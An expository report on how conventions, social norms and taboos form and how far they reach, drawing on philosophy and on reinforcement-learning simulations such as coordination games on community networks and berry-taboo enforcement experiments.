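# Local conventions and universal norms: how groups of learning agents form rules and whether they can tell how far a rule reaches

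## Conventions, norms and taboos, and three meanings of "universal"

A social norm is a rule of conduct that the members of a group share and hold one another to, usually without any law behind it. Norms cover things like greetings, dress, food and fair shares, and they differ from one group to the next. Conventions also differ between groups. People follow a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, mostly because everyone else does. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long studied how such rules arise. Computer scientists now study this too, using populations of artificial agents that learn by trial and error and develop habits nobody programmed. Much of this work raises the difficult question of whether an agent that follows a rule can tell if the rule holds only in its own group or for everyone.

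Two imaginary towns are the running example. In town A, people scold and fine anyone they catch eating a certain pink berry, which is harmless, plentiful and free. In town B, nobody cares whether people eat it. A child who grows up in town A soon learns not to eat the berry, but can't tell from this whether the berry is harmful or eating it only brings punishment from the neighbours.

### Conventions

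The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who defined the term in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition clause by clause. Lewis starts from coordination problems, in which people gain by matching their actions and have more than one good way to do it. For example, two friends want to have dinner together at Luigi's or Fabio's, have no preference between the restaurants, and cannot talk beforehand. Each cell below gives one friend's payoff, then the other's.

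| | Other friend at Luigi's | Other friend at Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| One friend at Luigi's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| One friend at Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both ways of meeting are Nash equilibria, combinations of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. The payoffs give no reason to prefer one over the other. But if the friends happen to meet at Luigi's this week, each has a reason to go there next week, and meeting there can become a habit.

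For Lewis, a regularity in how a population acts in a recurring situation is a convention when it meets five conditions, which driving on the right illustrates. First, everyone drives on the right. Second, everyone expects everyone else to do so. Third, people have roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes. Fourth, if all drivers but perhaps one keep right, everyone wants the remaining one to keep right too. Fifth, there is an alternative, driving on the left, that everyone would likewise want everyone to follow if nearly everyone kept left. This last condition captures the sense in which conventions are arbitrary. Lewis also requires that all five facts be common knowledge: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

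That last requirement looks too strong for all but small groups. Large societies plainly have conventions, but Binmore (2008) points out in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?* that, on the usual formal treatment of knowledge, it is almost impossible for something to become common knowledge in a large society.

An objection by the philosopher Tyler Burge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, matters more here. Burge imagines an isolated society with a single language, whose members believe as a point of religion that no other language is possible. He argues that their language is still a convention, because it came about by historical accident and they could have learned, with about the same effort, a different one that did the same job. A convention can therefore be arbitrary without anyone thinking that it is. This seems right, and it means that an agent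 can follow a convention all its life without knowing that it is one. In this report, a convention is a shared way of acting that people keep to because others do, where another way would have worked as well, whether or not they realise this.

### Norms, taboos and silly rules

Conventions are more or less self-enforcing, since a driver who switches sides alone will crash. Many other rules require people to give something up. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri treats these as the central case in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the cheater gets 4. A player therefore gets 1 more by cheating, whatever the other does. In this game, called the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate, even when expecting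 the other to. Bicchieri calls such situations mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests conflict but everyone can gain.

On her definition, a rule is a social norm in a population when enough members know that it exists and applies to this kind of situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (empirical expectations) and that enough others expect them to follow it (normative expectations). Some people also need to believe that those who expect compliance may reward or punish them. A person who prefers to comply on these terms reranks the outcomes of the dilemma, with mutual cooperation first, mutual cheating second, cheating a cooperator third, and being the one who gets cheated last. The best reply is now to match the other player's move, so the norm has turned the dilemma into a coordination game.

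Bicchieri defines a norm relative to a population, so the same rule can be a norm in one town and not in another. She also concludes that a norm can exist where nobody visibly follows it. The Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972, mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and so create a debt. They had norms of reciprocity but avoided situations where those norms would apply. Prohibitions are similarly hard to observe, because people follow them by not doing something. A visitor to town A who notices that nobody eats pink berries cannot tell from this whether people forbid it, dislike the taste or have never thought of trying them.

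Read strictly, however, Bicchieri's definition does not easily fit the pink berry taboo, because it covers mixed-motive games and leaving a harmless berry on its bush produces no joint gain. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, grants that some norms, such as those of honour killing, do not seem to provide any collective good.

The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast define social norms more broadly. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), they treat norms as a community's evaluations of behaviour as good or bad. These evaluations are more than private opinions because people expect any representative member of the community to share them. Hadfield and Weingast describe the sorting of conduct with the machine learning term "classifier", which means a function that assigns labels to items, as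 a spam filter does with email.

Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, had already built a small model that shows why people need to sort acts the same way. A seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and can cheat either one. Losing one buyer's business for a period is not enough to deter the seller, but losing both is. Each buyer has a private view of what counts as cheating, so without a common list they will not boycott at the same time. Buyers also lose something by staying away, so each will take part only if the list covers enough of what that buyer objects to. Punishment is therefore partly a coordination problem. The model concerns legal order, where an identifiable institution supplies the list. Informal norms have no such institution, but people still need to agree on what to punish.

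Most research on learning agents uses this idea of a shared classification, and it fits the berry example. From here on, a norm means a shared division of behaviour into permitted and forbidden, backed by sanctions. A sanction is any response to an act that rewards or punishes the actor, from a frown to a fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* uses nearly the same wording for norms, and Leibo and colleagues, whose definition appears in the discussion of language-model agents, also tie norms to sanctions.

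A taboo is a norm that forbids an act, whether or not the act does harm. If the people of A also punished eating a poisonous mushroom, that ban would be a taboo too. The berry taboo is also a silly rule, meaning an enforced norm whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. The term comes from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), which separates silly rules from important ones. The name is a little misleading, since having such rules may well affect a group.

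The people of Town B also classify berry-eating, but as permitted. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) stresses that groups classify nearly every act as permitted or not, and that the freedom to read what one likes is as much a norm as a ban on blasphemous books. So both towns have a norm about the berry, and the two norms conflict.

The scope of a norm is the set of people and places to which it applies. A norm may apply to the residents of A, to anyone who enters A, or to everybody, and fines given to residents in the market square are compatible with all three. Hadfield and Weingast list the scope of the relevant community among the questions that an account of norms must answer, but they concentrate on the question of where the evaluations come from.

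### How a side of the road acquires moral force

Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms. Once everyone drives on the right, each driver can see that the others expect and want him to do the same, and he wants to do so himself. He ought to do what suits both him and everyone else unless he has a stronger reason not to, so he ought to keep right. If he doesn't, the others see him acting against their wishes and his own, and they will tend to reproach, punish or distrust him. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, and that rational agents could in principle keep a convention forever without regarding it as a norm or enforcing it. The two points are compatible, since many conventions become norms even though they need not.

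In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri reads the "ought" in "you ought to drive on the right" as prudential, meaning that you should do so if you do not want to kill or die. Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone, however, observe in *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions* that people regard a driver on the wrong side as reckless and irresponsible, not just as someone who has failed to coordinate.

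*Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) describes the same growth with an example about walking. People keep to the right of a pedestrian street out of habit. When nearly everyone does so, keeping right also prevents collisions, and the habit becomes a convention. After a while it may come to seem the proper way to walk, and somebody might then keep carefully to the right of an empty street in the middle of the night. This is an illustration, not a finding, but it isolates the change well because the behaviour continues after the reason for the convention, avoiding collisions, has gone.

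An American who condemns a driver for keeping left in Chicago need not condemn anyone for keeping left in London. The driver is blamed for the danger, which depends on what the other drivers are doing. The moral judgement therefore rests on a general rule, "do not endanger people on the road", which may well hold everywhere, and on a local fact that determines what the rule requires in Chicago. An agent that learned only "driving on the left is wrong" would miss that connection and misjudge every driver in London. The pink berry example has almost no general rule of this kind behind it, except perhaps that one should not upset one's neighbours.

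### Three meanings of "universal"

When people call a rule universal they may have any of three things in mind, and arguments about norms often slide between them.

A rule is *universally practised* if every group in fact follows it. The berry taboo is not universally practised, because the people of B eat the berry.

A rule is *universally applied* if those who hold it take it to apply to everyone, including outsiders who live elsewhere and never agreed to it. This depends on the attitudes and sanctions of the people who hold the rule, not on how many groups hold it. Suppose the people of A hear that berries are on sale in B and are disgusted with the people there. They now apply their taboo universally, though it is no more widely practised than before. If they instead fine visitors from B for eating berries in A but do not mind what those visitors eat at home, they apply the taboo to outsiders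 only within their own town, so it is not universally applied.

A rule is *practice-independent* if it would bind even if nobody practised it. Bicchieri's 2014 chapter opens with the last person alive on earth, a former member of a motorcycle gang whose members all wore red bandannas and took offence at anyone who did not. The survivor still has the bandanna, but the norm is gone because nobody is left to expect him to wear it or resent him if he doesn't. The berry taboo, as an outsider would describe it, would vanish with the people of A in the same way. Bicchieri contrasts social norms with what we usually call moral norms, such as the ban on harming others without reason. Moral norms have universal content, and people feel bound by them regardless of what others do. For example, the fact that nobody else pays is a passable excuse for not paying one's dues, but a soldier cannot excuse killing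 prisoners by saying that all his fellow soldiers did it.

A rule can have one of these properties and lack another. If every country in the world switched to driving on the right, the rule would be universally practised, but it would still be a convention. Explorers who then found an island where people drove on the left would have no grounds to blame the islanders. Conversely, armies have broken the ban on killing prisoners on a large scale, yet few people think the ban lapsed on those occasions. Bicchieri also mentions the religious person who wears a skullcap as part of a compact with God and would do so whatever others did. For that person the duty is practice-independent, but it need not apply to anyone outside the faith. Burge's isolated society has never met another, so it would wrongly describe its language as universally practised.

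The three meanings also differ in what an observer could find out. Visiting every group would show whether they all follow a rule. To find out how widely people apply it, an observer has to watch whom they sanction and for conduct in which places, or ask them. Observation cannot establish that a rule is practice-independent, and philosophers disagree about whether any rule is. Gilbert Harman, for example, holds that moral truths result from social convention and are true only relative to it. An experiment can measure whether an agent *treats* a rule as practice-independent, which is roughly what psychologists do when they ask children to tell moral rules from conventional ones.

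People do seem to link these judgements. Hawkins and colleagues note that people may see prescriptive norms, which say what one ought to do, as less subjective and more likely to apply outside their own community. Mellema and colleagues add that people judge others by moral norms that those others do not hold. So when a habit becomes a moral norm in A, people there may start to claim that it applies more widely, even though nothing has happened in B.

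Later sections always specify which of the three senses applies. Hadfield and Weingast use "universality" in a fourth sense, as the requirement that a legal order's common rules serve the interests of every agent whose help is needed to enforce them.

### Agents that learn from reward, and agents that model minds

Most of the artificial agents in this field learn by reinforcement. A reinforcement learner finds itself in some situation, or state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and finds itself in a new state. Over many rounds it adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more reward. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s, and after each step corrects it:

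Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. The term with "max" is the estimated value of the best action available in s′. γ sets how much future rewards count, and α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The part in square brackets is the surprise, meaning the gap between what the learner got and what it had predicted.

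In town A, such a learner gains 1 from eating a berry, but half the time someone catches it and it pays a fine of 3. Suppose it ignores future rewards (γ = 0), has an α of 0.1, and starts with an estimate of 0. The first time, it eats unseen, and the estimate rises to 0.1. The second time, it is fined, for a net reward of −2, and the estimate drops to −0.11. With enough further tries, the estimate will hover around the average reward of −0.5, which is worse than the 0 it gets for leaving the berry alone. In town B, the same process moves the estimate toward 1.

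What the learner does depends on what its state contains. If it cannot perceive which town it is in, it has a single estimate for both. If it eats equally often in each town, that estimate settles at about 0.25 and it eats in both towns. If it has three-quarters of its meals in A, the estimate settles at about −0.125 and it eats in neither. A group marker, an observable cue such as colour or place that shows which group an agent belongs to, can let the learner keep separate estimates.

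The fines come from other agents, who are learning too. The standard formal setting for this is the Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everybody's actions, and a reward function for each agent, which may also depend on what everybody does. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and actions. In town A, eating and fining are both actions, and a fine lowers another agent's reward. The fined agent receives a lower number, much as it would if a thorn had pricked it.

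Q-learning is *model-free*, meaning the learner uses past rewards to find out which actions are worth taking, without a model of how the world or other agents work. A *planning* agent builds a model of the world. It might learn that eating a berry near people in A leads to a fine half the time, and work out, without having tried it, that it could carry the berries to B and eat them there. Its model can represent the neighbours simply as moving hazards.

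A *mind-modelling* agent, one with what psychologists call a theory of mind, represents what other agents believe, want or hold to be right, and uses this to predict how they will behave. It might conclude that the people of A think eating berries is wrong. From that one belief it can predict that they will also fine a third party for it, that a traveller from A will wince at a fruit stall in B, and that a host in A will be angry to learn afterwards that the pie contained berries. These kinds of agent are harder to separate in practice than in theory, since a large neural network trained only on reward may come to represent a good deal about its surroundings without being explicitly trained to do so.

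Lewis and Bicchieri both include expectations about other people in their definitions, so strictly speaking a model-free learner has neither conventions nor norms, however well it behaves. Definitions based on sanctions are less demanding. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute defines normative competence as a computational ability to detect sanctions, trace them to particular behaviours and adjust accordingly, without mentioning beliefs. Simulations give some support to leaving beliefs out. Hawkins and colleagues review models in which quite simple, self-centred agents arrive at shared signalling systems, which some researchers take as evidence that elaborate social reasoning is unnecessary. Hawkins and colleagues disagree, because models that account for flexible human inference in conversation do need such reasoning, and the simple agents have mostly faced simple tasks. Even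 if simple agents can reach a shared rule, that does not show they can recognise that another group has a different one.

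## How reward learners settle on one convention or on many

### A chance majority grows

Most simulations of how conventions arise use a pure coordination game, in which both agents get +1 if their actions match and −1 if they differ. This is the restaurant problem with a penalty for missing each other. With two actions, the game is a simple model of drivers choosing a side of the road. The payoffs favour neither side, so if everyone ends up on the left, the cause must be the order of events.

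Suppose the agents are Q-learners. Each meeting is over in one move and looks like every other, so there are no states to tell apart and no future rewards to count. The update rule shrinks to

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r − Q(a) ]

With α = 0.5, the new estimate lies halfway between the old one and the reward just received. Each agent stores one estimate for each of the two sides and picks the side with the higher estimate. If the estimates are equal, it picks either side with equal probability.

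The table below shows four such agents, whose estimates all start at 0. Each cell gives the side an agent chose, the reward it got, and its new estimates for left and right.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | left, +1 (0.5, 0) | left, +1 (0.75, 0) | left, +1 (0.875, 0) | left |
| Agent 2 | left, +1 (0.5, 0) | left, −1 (−0.25, 0) | right, −1 (−0.25, −0.5) | left |
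| Agent 3 | left, −1 (−0.5, 0) | right, −1 (−0.5, −0.5) | left, +1 (0.25, −0.5) | left |
| Agent 4 | right, −1 (0, −0.5) | left, +1 (0.5, −0.5) | left, −1 (−0.25, −0.5) | left |

In round 1, the coin flips put three agents on the left. Agents 3 and 4 clash, and both change sides. In round 2, agents 2 and 3 clash, after which agent 2 prefers the right and agent 3 is indifferent. Agent 3's coin lands on left. In round 3, agents 2 and 4 clash, but agent 4 stays on the left because its record on the right is even worse. Agent 2 has now failed on both sides and returns to the left, where it once succeeded. From round 4 on, everyone drives on the left, every meeting gives a reward of +1, and no agent has a reason to change. If agent 3's coin had landed on right, the four would have split evenly in round 3, and they might have ended up on the right.

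If agents always changed sides after a clash, the totals would never move, because every clash involves one left-driver and one right-driver. The majority grows because agents remember earlier meetings too, and those in the minority build up worse records, since the same number of clashes is spread over fewer agents. In a large population where a share p drives on the left, a left-driver earns 2p − 1 per meeting on average and a right-driver earns 1 − 2p. With 60% on the left, these averages are 0.2 and −0.2; with 90%, they are 0.8 and −0.8. The incentive to join the majority is therefore small when its lead is small, and it grows as more agents join.

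### One convention for everybody

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, proved that an even simpler rule is bound to produce a convention. Under their "highest cumulative reward" rule, an agent switches to the other action if that action has earned it more in total over some number of recent rounds. They required that the rule not use the names of the actions or the identities of other agents. In their example, a factory's robots must all use the same one of two new attachments. The designer could not have told them which to pick, because he or she programmed them before either attachment existed.

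With two actions, this rule is the same as copying the majority. An agent earns +1 on the left or −1 on the right when it meets a left-driver, and −1 on the left or +1 on the right when it meets a right-driver. So its total for left minus its total for right equals the number of left-drivers it has met minus the number of right-drivers. The equivalence fails with three or more actions, because an agent can no longer tell from a −1 which action its partner took.

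The theorem assumes that partners meet at random across the whole population. The probability that everyone has settled on one action approaches 1 over time, and once they have settled, they never switch. The theorem also covers a version of the prisoner's dilemma, but there the rule was so slow that Shoham and Tennenholtz judged it useless for most practical purposes.

Reward learners settle on one convention quickly in the coordination game. In simulations of 100 agents, with one random pair meeting at a time, more than 85% of the agents had chosen the same action after 800 meetings, or about 16 per agent, in 3,010 of 4,000 runs. That figure rose to 3,298 when agents wiped their memory each time they switched actions. Forgetting helps because old records describe a population that has since changed.

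*Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (Sen and Airiau, 2007) introduced more standard learning methods. Each agent played against a changing series of partners from the population and learned from the results. Sen and Airiau called this social learning, though psychologists mostly use that phrase for learning by watching others, and these agents saw only the meetings they took part in. Because every partner was learning too, it was not obvious that the population would settle on any convention.

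Reward learners can settle on one convention even when they meet only nearby agents. In *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008) placed 225 agents on a 15-by-15 grid, where each met only agents within a certain distance. Agents chose left or right and received 4 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. A convention counted as established once the average payoff reached 3.5, which is about the highest possible when agents choose at random in a tenth of their rounds, as the Q-learners did. The Q-learners took about 100 rounds to reach it, while two other learning methods took about 1,000 and 50,000. Left and right each won in roughly half of the runs, as expected in a game that favours neither.

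Agents on the grid who met only their four nearest neighbours agreed sooner than agents who met everyone, since they met the same few partners more often. They did not split into local patches of left-drivers and right-drivers. *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, describes a grid with one agent that always drove on the left and another that always drove on the right. The researchers expected each to win over the agents around it, but in the runs they show, the whole grid ended up on the right. A likely reason is that neighbourhoods on a grid overlap, so a convention can spread from one to the next across the whole grid.

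### Why the result may be local

The usual test of whether a convention has emerged, which James Kittock proposed in 1993, is whether at least 90% of agents choose the same action. This detects a convention that all or nearly all the simulated agents follow, but it cannot distinguish a population with several conventions from one with none. If five equal communities each settle on a different action, each action has a 20% share, as it would if agents chose among the five at random.

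The same three researchers report that in the 2007 experiments two populations that met only rarely could develop different conventions. Economists had long described this pattern in human societies. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, reviews models in which people know only their own experience and a sample of their group's, usually choose what would have worked best given that experience, and occasionally do something else. Chance plays a large part in which convention such a group reaches, so groups that rarely interact can end up with different ones even if they are otherwise alike. Young calls this "local conformity/global diversity". For example, the standard treatment for some medical conditions in the United States differs markedly between regions, even where the cost of the procedures does not.

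Researchers working on artificial agents had mostly treated such pockets as a temporary nuisance. In simulations by Joshua Epstein, and by Daniel Villatoro and colleagues, small groups held on to a different action from the majority and usually took a long time to merge with the rest. Other researchers looked for ways to speed up the merging, for example by letting agents cut their links and form new ones.

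In 2017, Hu and Leung challenged this view in *Achieving Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems by Stable Local Conventions under Community Networks*. They put Q-learners on networks of communities with many links inside them and few between them. In every round, each agent played the +1/−1 game with a randomly chosen neighbour. Each agent had five actions, a learning rate of 0.5, and a one-in-ten chance of experimenting instead of taking the action it estimated to be best.

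The main variable is the separation degree, σ, the share of an agent's neighbours who belong to its own community. An agent with 20 neighbours has on average 14 in its community at σ = 0.7, and 18 at σ = 0.9. Hu and Leung varied σ from 0.1 to 0.9, along with the number of communities (10, 20 or 40), their average size (50, 75 or 100 agents), the spread of those sizes, and the average number of neighbours (10, 20 or 40). This gave 729 types of network. They generated 1,000 of each type and ran every network for 100,000 rounds.

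To get past the weakness of the 90% test, they measured two things. Both use entropy, which shows how evenly a group spreads over the available actions. It is 0 if everyone picks the same action and log₂ 5, or about 2.32, if agents spread evenly over all five. The *conformity* of a community c is

γ_c = 1 − H(a|c) / log₂|A|, where H(a|c) = −Σ p(a|c) log₂ p(a|c)

Here |A| is the number of actions and p(a|c) is the share of the community that chooses action a. Conformity is 1 if the whole community does the same thing and 0 if it spreads evenly. The conformity of the whole system, γ, is the average over communities, weighted by size. *Diversity* applies the same idea to the entire population and ignores communities:

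δ = H(a) / log₂|A|

Diversity is 0 if everybody chooses the same action and 1 if the population as a whole spreads evenly across the actions. Both numbers are needed to distinguish the cases that the 90% test treats as the same.

| Population with five actions | Conformity γ | Diversity δ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 0 | 1 |
| One convention everywhere | 1 | 0 |
| Two equal communities, each with its own convention | 1 | 0.43 |
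| Five equal communities, each with its own convention | 1 | 1 |

Up to a separation of about 0.7, agents still generally passed the 90% mark, conformity rose to nearly 1, and diversity fell to a low value. At 0.8 and 0.9, almost no network passed it. In a typical run, the most popular action never reached 60% of agents at 0.8, or 40% at 0.9. Agents did coordinate within each community, but the communities settled on different conventions. Within the first 500 rounds, conformity rose from about 0 to about 1, while diversity fell only to about 0.65 at a separation of 0.8 and about 0.85 at 0.9. Both measures stayed at those levels for the remaining 99,500 rounds.

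The diversity figures also show roughly how much the communities affected each other. If ten communities each picked one of five actions independently, diversity would average about 0.86, and with more communities it would be closer to 1. At a separation of 0.9, then, the communities chose almost independently. At 0.8, they still influenced one another, but not enough to agree.

The agents' average payoff started near −0.5, when choices were random, and rose to about 0.5 at a separation of 0.8 and 0.56 at 0.9. Most of the shortfall from 1 comes from experimenting, because agents who pick at random in a tenth of their rounds would average about 0.7 even if they all shared one convention. So at 0.9, disagreement between communities lowered an agent's payoff by a little over a tenth of a point per round. Payoffs were higher at 0.9 than at 0.8, even though the conventions differed more, because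 agents met outsiders less often.

Communities settled faster when they were small, when agents had many neighbours and when there were fewer actions to choose from. The number of other communities made little difference to the speed, which fits Hu and Leung's explanation that the communities are nearly isolated because the links between them are sparse.

It is less clear why the border lies between 0.7 and 0.8. Once a community has settled, a member with 70% of its neighbours inside earns about 0.4 per meeting by following the local convention. If all the outsiders shared some other convention, following theirs would earn about −0.4, so a settled community should keep its own convention at any separation above 0.5. The border is probably higher because communities influence each other before any of them has settled, and because a learning rate of 0.5 gives agents short memories, so a brief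 run of meetings with outsiders can make an agent switch conventions.

### How long local conventions last

A hundred thousand rounds without change is good evidence against the view that local conventions are always transitory, but it does not show that they last forever. The earlier simulations used networks without clear communities, so both sets of results can be right. Young also describes norms as staying the same for long periods, then shifting suddenly once enough people have changed. Foot binding in China lasted for centuries and almost disappeared within a generation.

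Hu and Leung's agents never move and never refuse to adapt. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) changed both in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*. Their population starts with one convention, except for a committed minority that follows another and never gives it up. Members of this minority may also move by swapping places with a neighbour. The other agents do not initiate swaps, and they copy whichever convention has been more common among their neighbours over the current and recent rounds. They do not learn from reward, but Shoham and Tennenholtz's equivalence suggests that the difference is not large in a game with two actions.

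The researchers estimated how big the minority must be for its convention to reach half of the population. In one set of runs with 100 agents and 200 rounds, this threshold was between 28% and 40%, depending on the network, when the minority stayed still. It fell to between 8% and 19% when the minority's members moved in a tenth or a quarter of the rounds. Shymanski and colleagues say movement lowers the threshold tenfold. These figures show a smaller drop, though thresholds also fall as runs get longer. In many set-ups, the minority's convention always prevailed eventually.

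If a committed minority is static and no ordinary agent has enough committed neighbours, the old convention survives, however long the run. A moving minority keeps creating new local majorities by chance, and some of these spread. Longer memory protects the old convention because agents go on counting what their neighbours did earlier, although each extra round of memory adds less protection than the one before.

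This suggests that local conventions persist partly because communities have little contact, and partly because people who cross the border adapt to local ways or go home. If a town drives on the left, visitors who switch sides on arrival don't threaten its convention, however many come, but a modest number of settlers who insist on driving on the right could eventually change it. This is an extrapolation, since Shymanski and colleagues did not simulate separate communities with rival conventions or let ordinary agents move.

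### Agents with different tastes

So far every convention has been as good as any other. In real life, people usually prefer some conventions to others, and each agent may need to learn a long sequence of moves before it can follow one. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, built a game with both features. Twenty-four agents live on a grid with 685 berry plants in five colours. Each agent has its own neural network, sees only a small area around itself, and starts with no knowledge of the game.

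An agent gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. It can recolour an unripe berry, but this takes time it could have spent eating. It can also "zap" another agent to remove it from play for a while. The more berries share a colour, the faster they ripen, and the effect is steep. All agents therefore do best if the whole field is one colour, but they have different favourites. Köster and colleagues say that a convention exists to the extent that the mix of colours differs from what would result if each agent worked only for its own favourite.

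In one long run, 11 agents preferred red, and the other groups had 5, 4 and 4 members. If everyone had followed their own taste, red would have made up about 46% of the field. At first each group planted its own colour. Then the blue group began to plant red, later the yellow group did too, and red spread. Agents also planted less and less overall, presumably because they were no longer undoing each other's work. So agents that learn only from their own rewards can come to support a convention that isn't their favourite, because doing so brings them more reward than holding out for the one they prefer.

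Existing conventions were hard to change. When the agents started in an all-yellow field, four groups with different favourite colours left it yellow. The field also stayed yellow when all 24 agents preferred red. Everyone would have gained from a switch, but a single agent who plants red in a yellow field spends time on berries that hardly ever ripen. An arbitrary feature could also decide which convention won: with four equal groups, the agents settled on whichever colour the researchers had made brightest on the screen.

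With four equal groups and a mixed field, no colour became dominant, because planting any one colour was likely to be wasted effort. Köster and colleagues call this the start-up problem. There was also a free-rider problem. Even when all agents had the same favourite, they stopped planting once about 58% of the berries shared a colour, because beyond that point each agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. Unlike on the road, building a convention here took separate work from following it, and reward learners did less of that work than would have been good for them.

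This game gave agents no reason to form local conventions, because ripening depended on colours across the whole map. But Köster and colleagues did test something close to whether agents recognise that groups differ. They trained 12 networks, of which five preferred red, three blue, two green and two yellow, and drew 24 players from them at random for each episode. By chance, some episodes had unusually many players that preferred blue. Agents that could tell the mix of preferences in their group might have settled on blue in those episodes and on red in others. The agents had some evidence of this mix, because each agent took on the colour it last planted. They did not learn to adapt to it, and instead learned one set of habits across all episodes and used it in every new group.

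The test is not very demanding because red-lovers would have been the largest group in most episodes, so an agent that always supported red would have lost little. It shows that these agents did not learn to adjust to their group, but not that reward learners cannot. Later work, including experiments in which language models form conventions, used quite different agents.

### What an agent inside a local convention can notice

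Agents in the coordination models cannot represent that their convention is local. Each of Hu and Leung's agents stores five numbers, one estimate per action. It keeps no record of whom it met, and nothing about a partner shows which community the partner comes from. Hu and Leung suggest future work on agents that know whom they are interacting with.

Living next to communities with other conventions does affect those numbers, but the effect is ambiguous. Suppose the whole population shares one convention and everyone experiments in a tenth of their rounds, choosing evenly among the five actions. An agent that follows the convention then fails in about 8% of its meetings because its partner tried something else, and its estimate for the conventional action averages 0.84. Now suppose the convention holds only in the agent's own community, at a separation of 0.9, and the other communities chose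 theirs independently. The agent then fails in about 15% of its meetings, and the estimate averages about 0.70.

The agent would get the same 0.70 if everyone shared its convention but experimented about twice as often. Its best action is the same in both cases, so it behaves the same way and has no reason to find out more. Someone has to collect all the agents' choices and sort them by community to see that there are several conventions. Hu and Leung could do this because they had built the network.

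## How a regularity becomes a punished taboo

Conventions more or less enforce themselves, but a taboo on a harmless berry has no built-in penalty. People benefit from eating the berry unless others punish them enough to outweigh the benefit, which requires noticing the eater and spending time or effort on a response.

The Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, show how an enforced rule differs from a regularity. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* retells an ethnography of their arrow-making. The men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, since they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers, and the others mock him for it. Their mockery is better evidence of a rule than the shared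 practices are, because those could be habit or taste.

Two experiments with reinforcement learners show how groups come to punish an act. In one, the researchers chose the taboos and the agents had to learn to enforce them. In the other, the agents' own punishments determined what became taboo.

### Learning to enforce a given taboo

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) places eight agents at a time in a small two-dimensional world full of coloured berries. A berry is worth 4 points, and there are enough for everybody. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only 100 time steps after an agent eats the berry. From then on, each berry the agent eats is worth 1 point. Nothing on the screen shows that an agent is poisoned.

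The delay makes it hard for the agent to work out which of its many earlier actions caused a later loss, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. By the time its berries lose value, it has eaten many other berries and met other agents. People face the same difficulty with some foods. Maize causes long-term health problems unless cooks first soak it in an alkaline solution, and many cultures that depend on maize do this without knowing why it helps.

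A taboo can help by bringing the loss closer to the act. In the conditions with a taboo, an agent that eats a forbidden berry changes colour in the eyes of the other agents. This mark shows what the agent did and has nothing to do with group membership. The agent cannot see its own mark. In an earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), the researchers explain that a visible mark would have solved the credit assignment problem by itself. Any agent can zap another one nearby, with these effects on their points:

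| Agent that gets zapped | Change for the agent that zaps | Change for its target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |

A zap removes the mark and takes away nearly as many points as the target would earn from nine berries. If a share q of an agent's targets are marked, the agent earns 15q − 20(1 − q) points per zap on average, so it gains from zapping only if more than 57% of its targets are marked. Even a correct zap lowers the group's total by 20 points, so the taboo benefits the group only if it prevents enough poisoning to make up for the points lost in enforcing it.

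Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. The *no rules* condition has no taboos, so agents never change colour. The *important rule* condition bans only the poisonous berry. The *silly rule* condition also bans one harmless berry, and eating either kind leads to the same mark and payoffs. They trained 15 populations of 12 agents in each of the two conditions with taboos, and drew eight agents from a population for each episode. Every agent is a separate neural network that starts from scratch, as in the berry-planting game from the previous section.

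Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one, they learned three things in a fixed order. They first stopped zapping unmarked agents, which only lost them points. Then they zapped marked agents more and more often. Finally, they ate fewer forbidden berries, which left fewer offenders to punish, so the number of punishments fell. Agents had to learn enforcement first because unskilled enforcers often miss, and a late or missed punishment teaches the offender little. After this early learning, groups with a taboo earned more than groups without one, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment.

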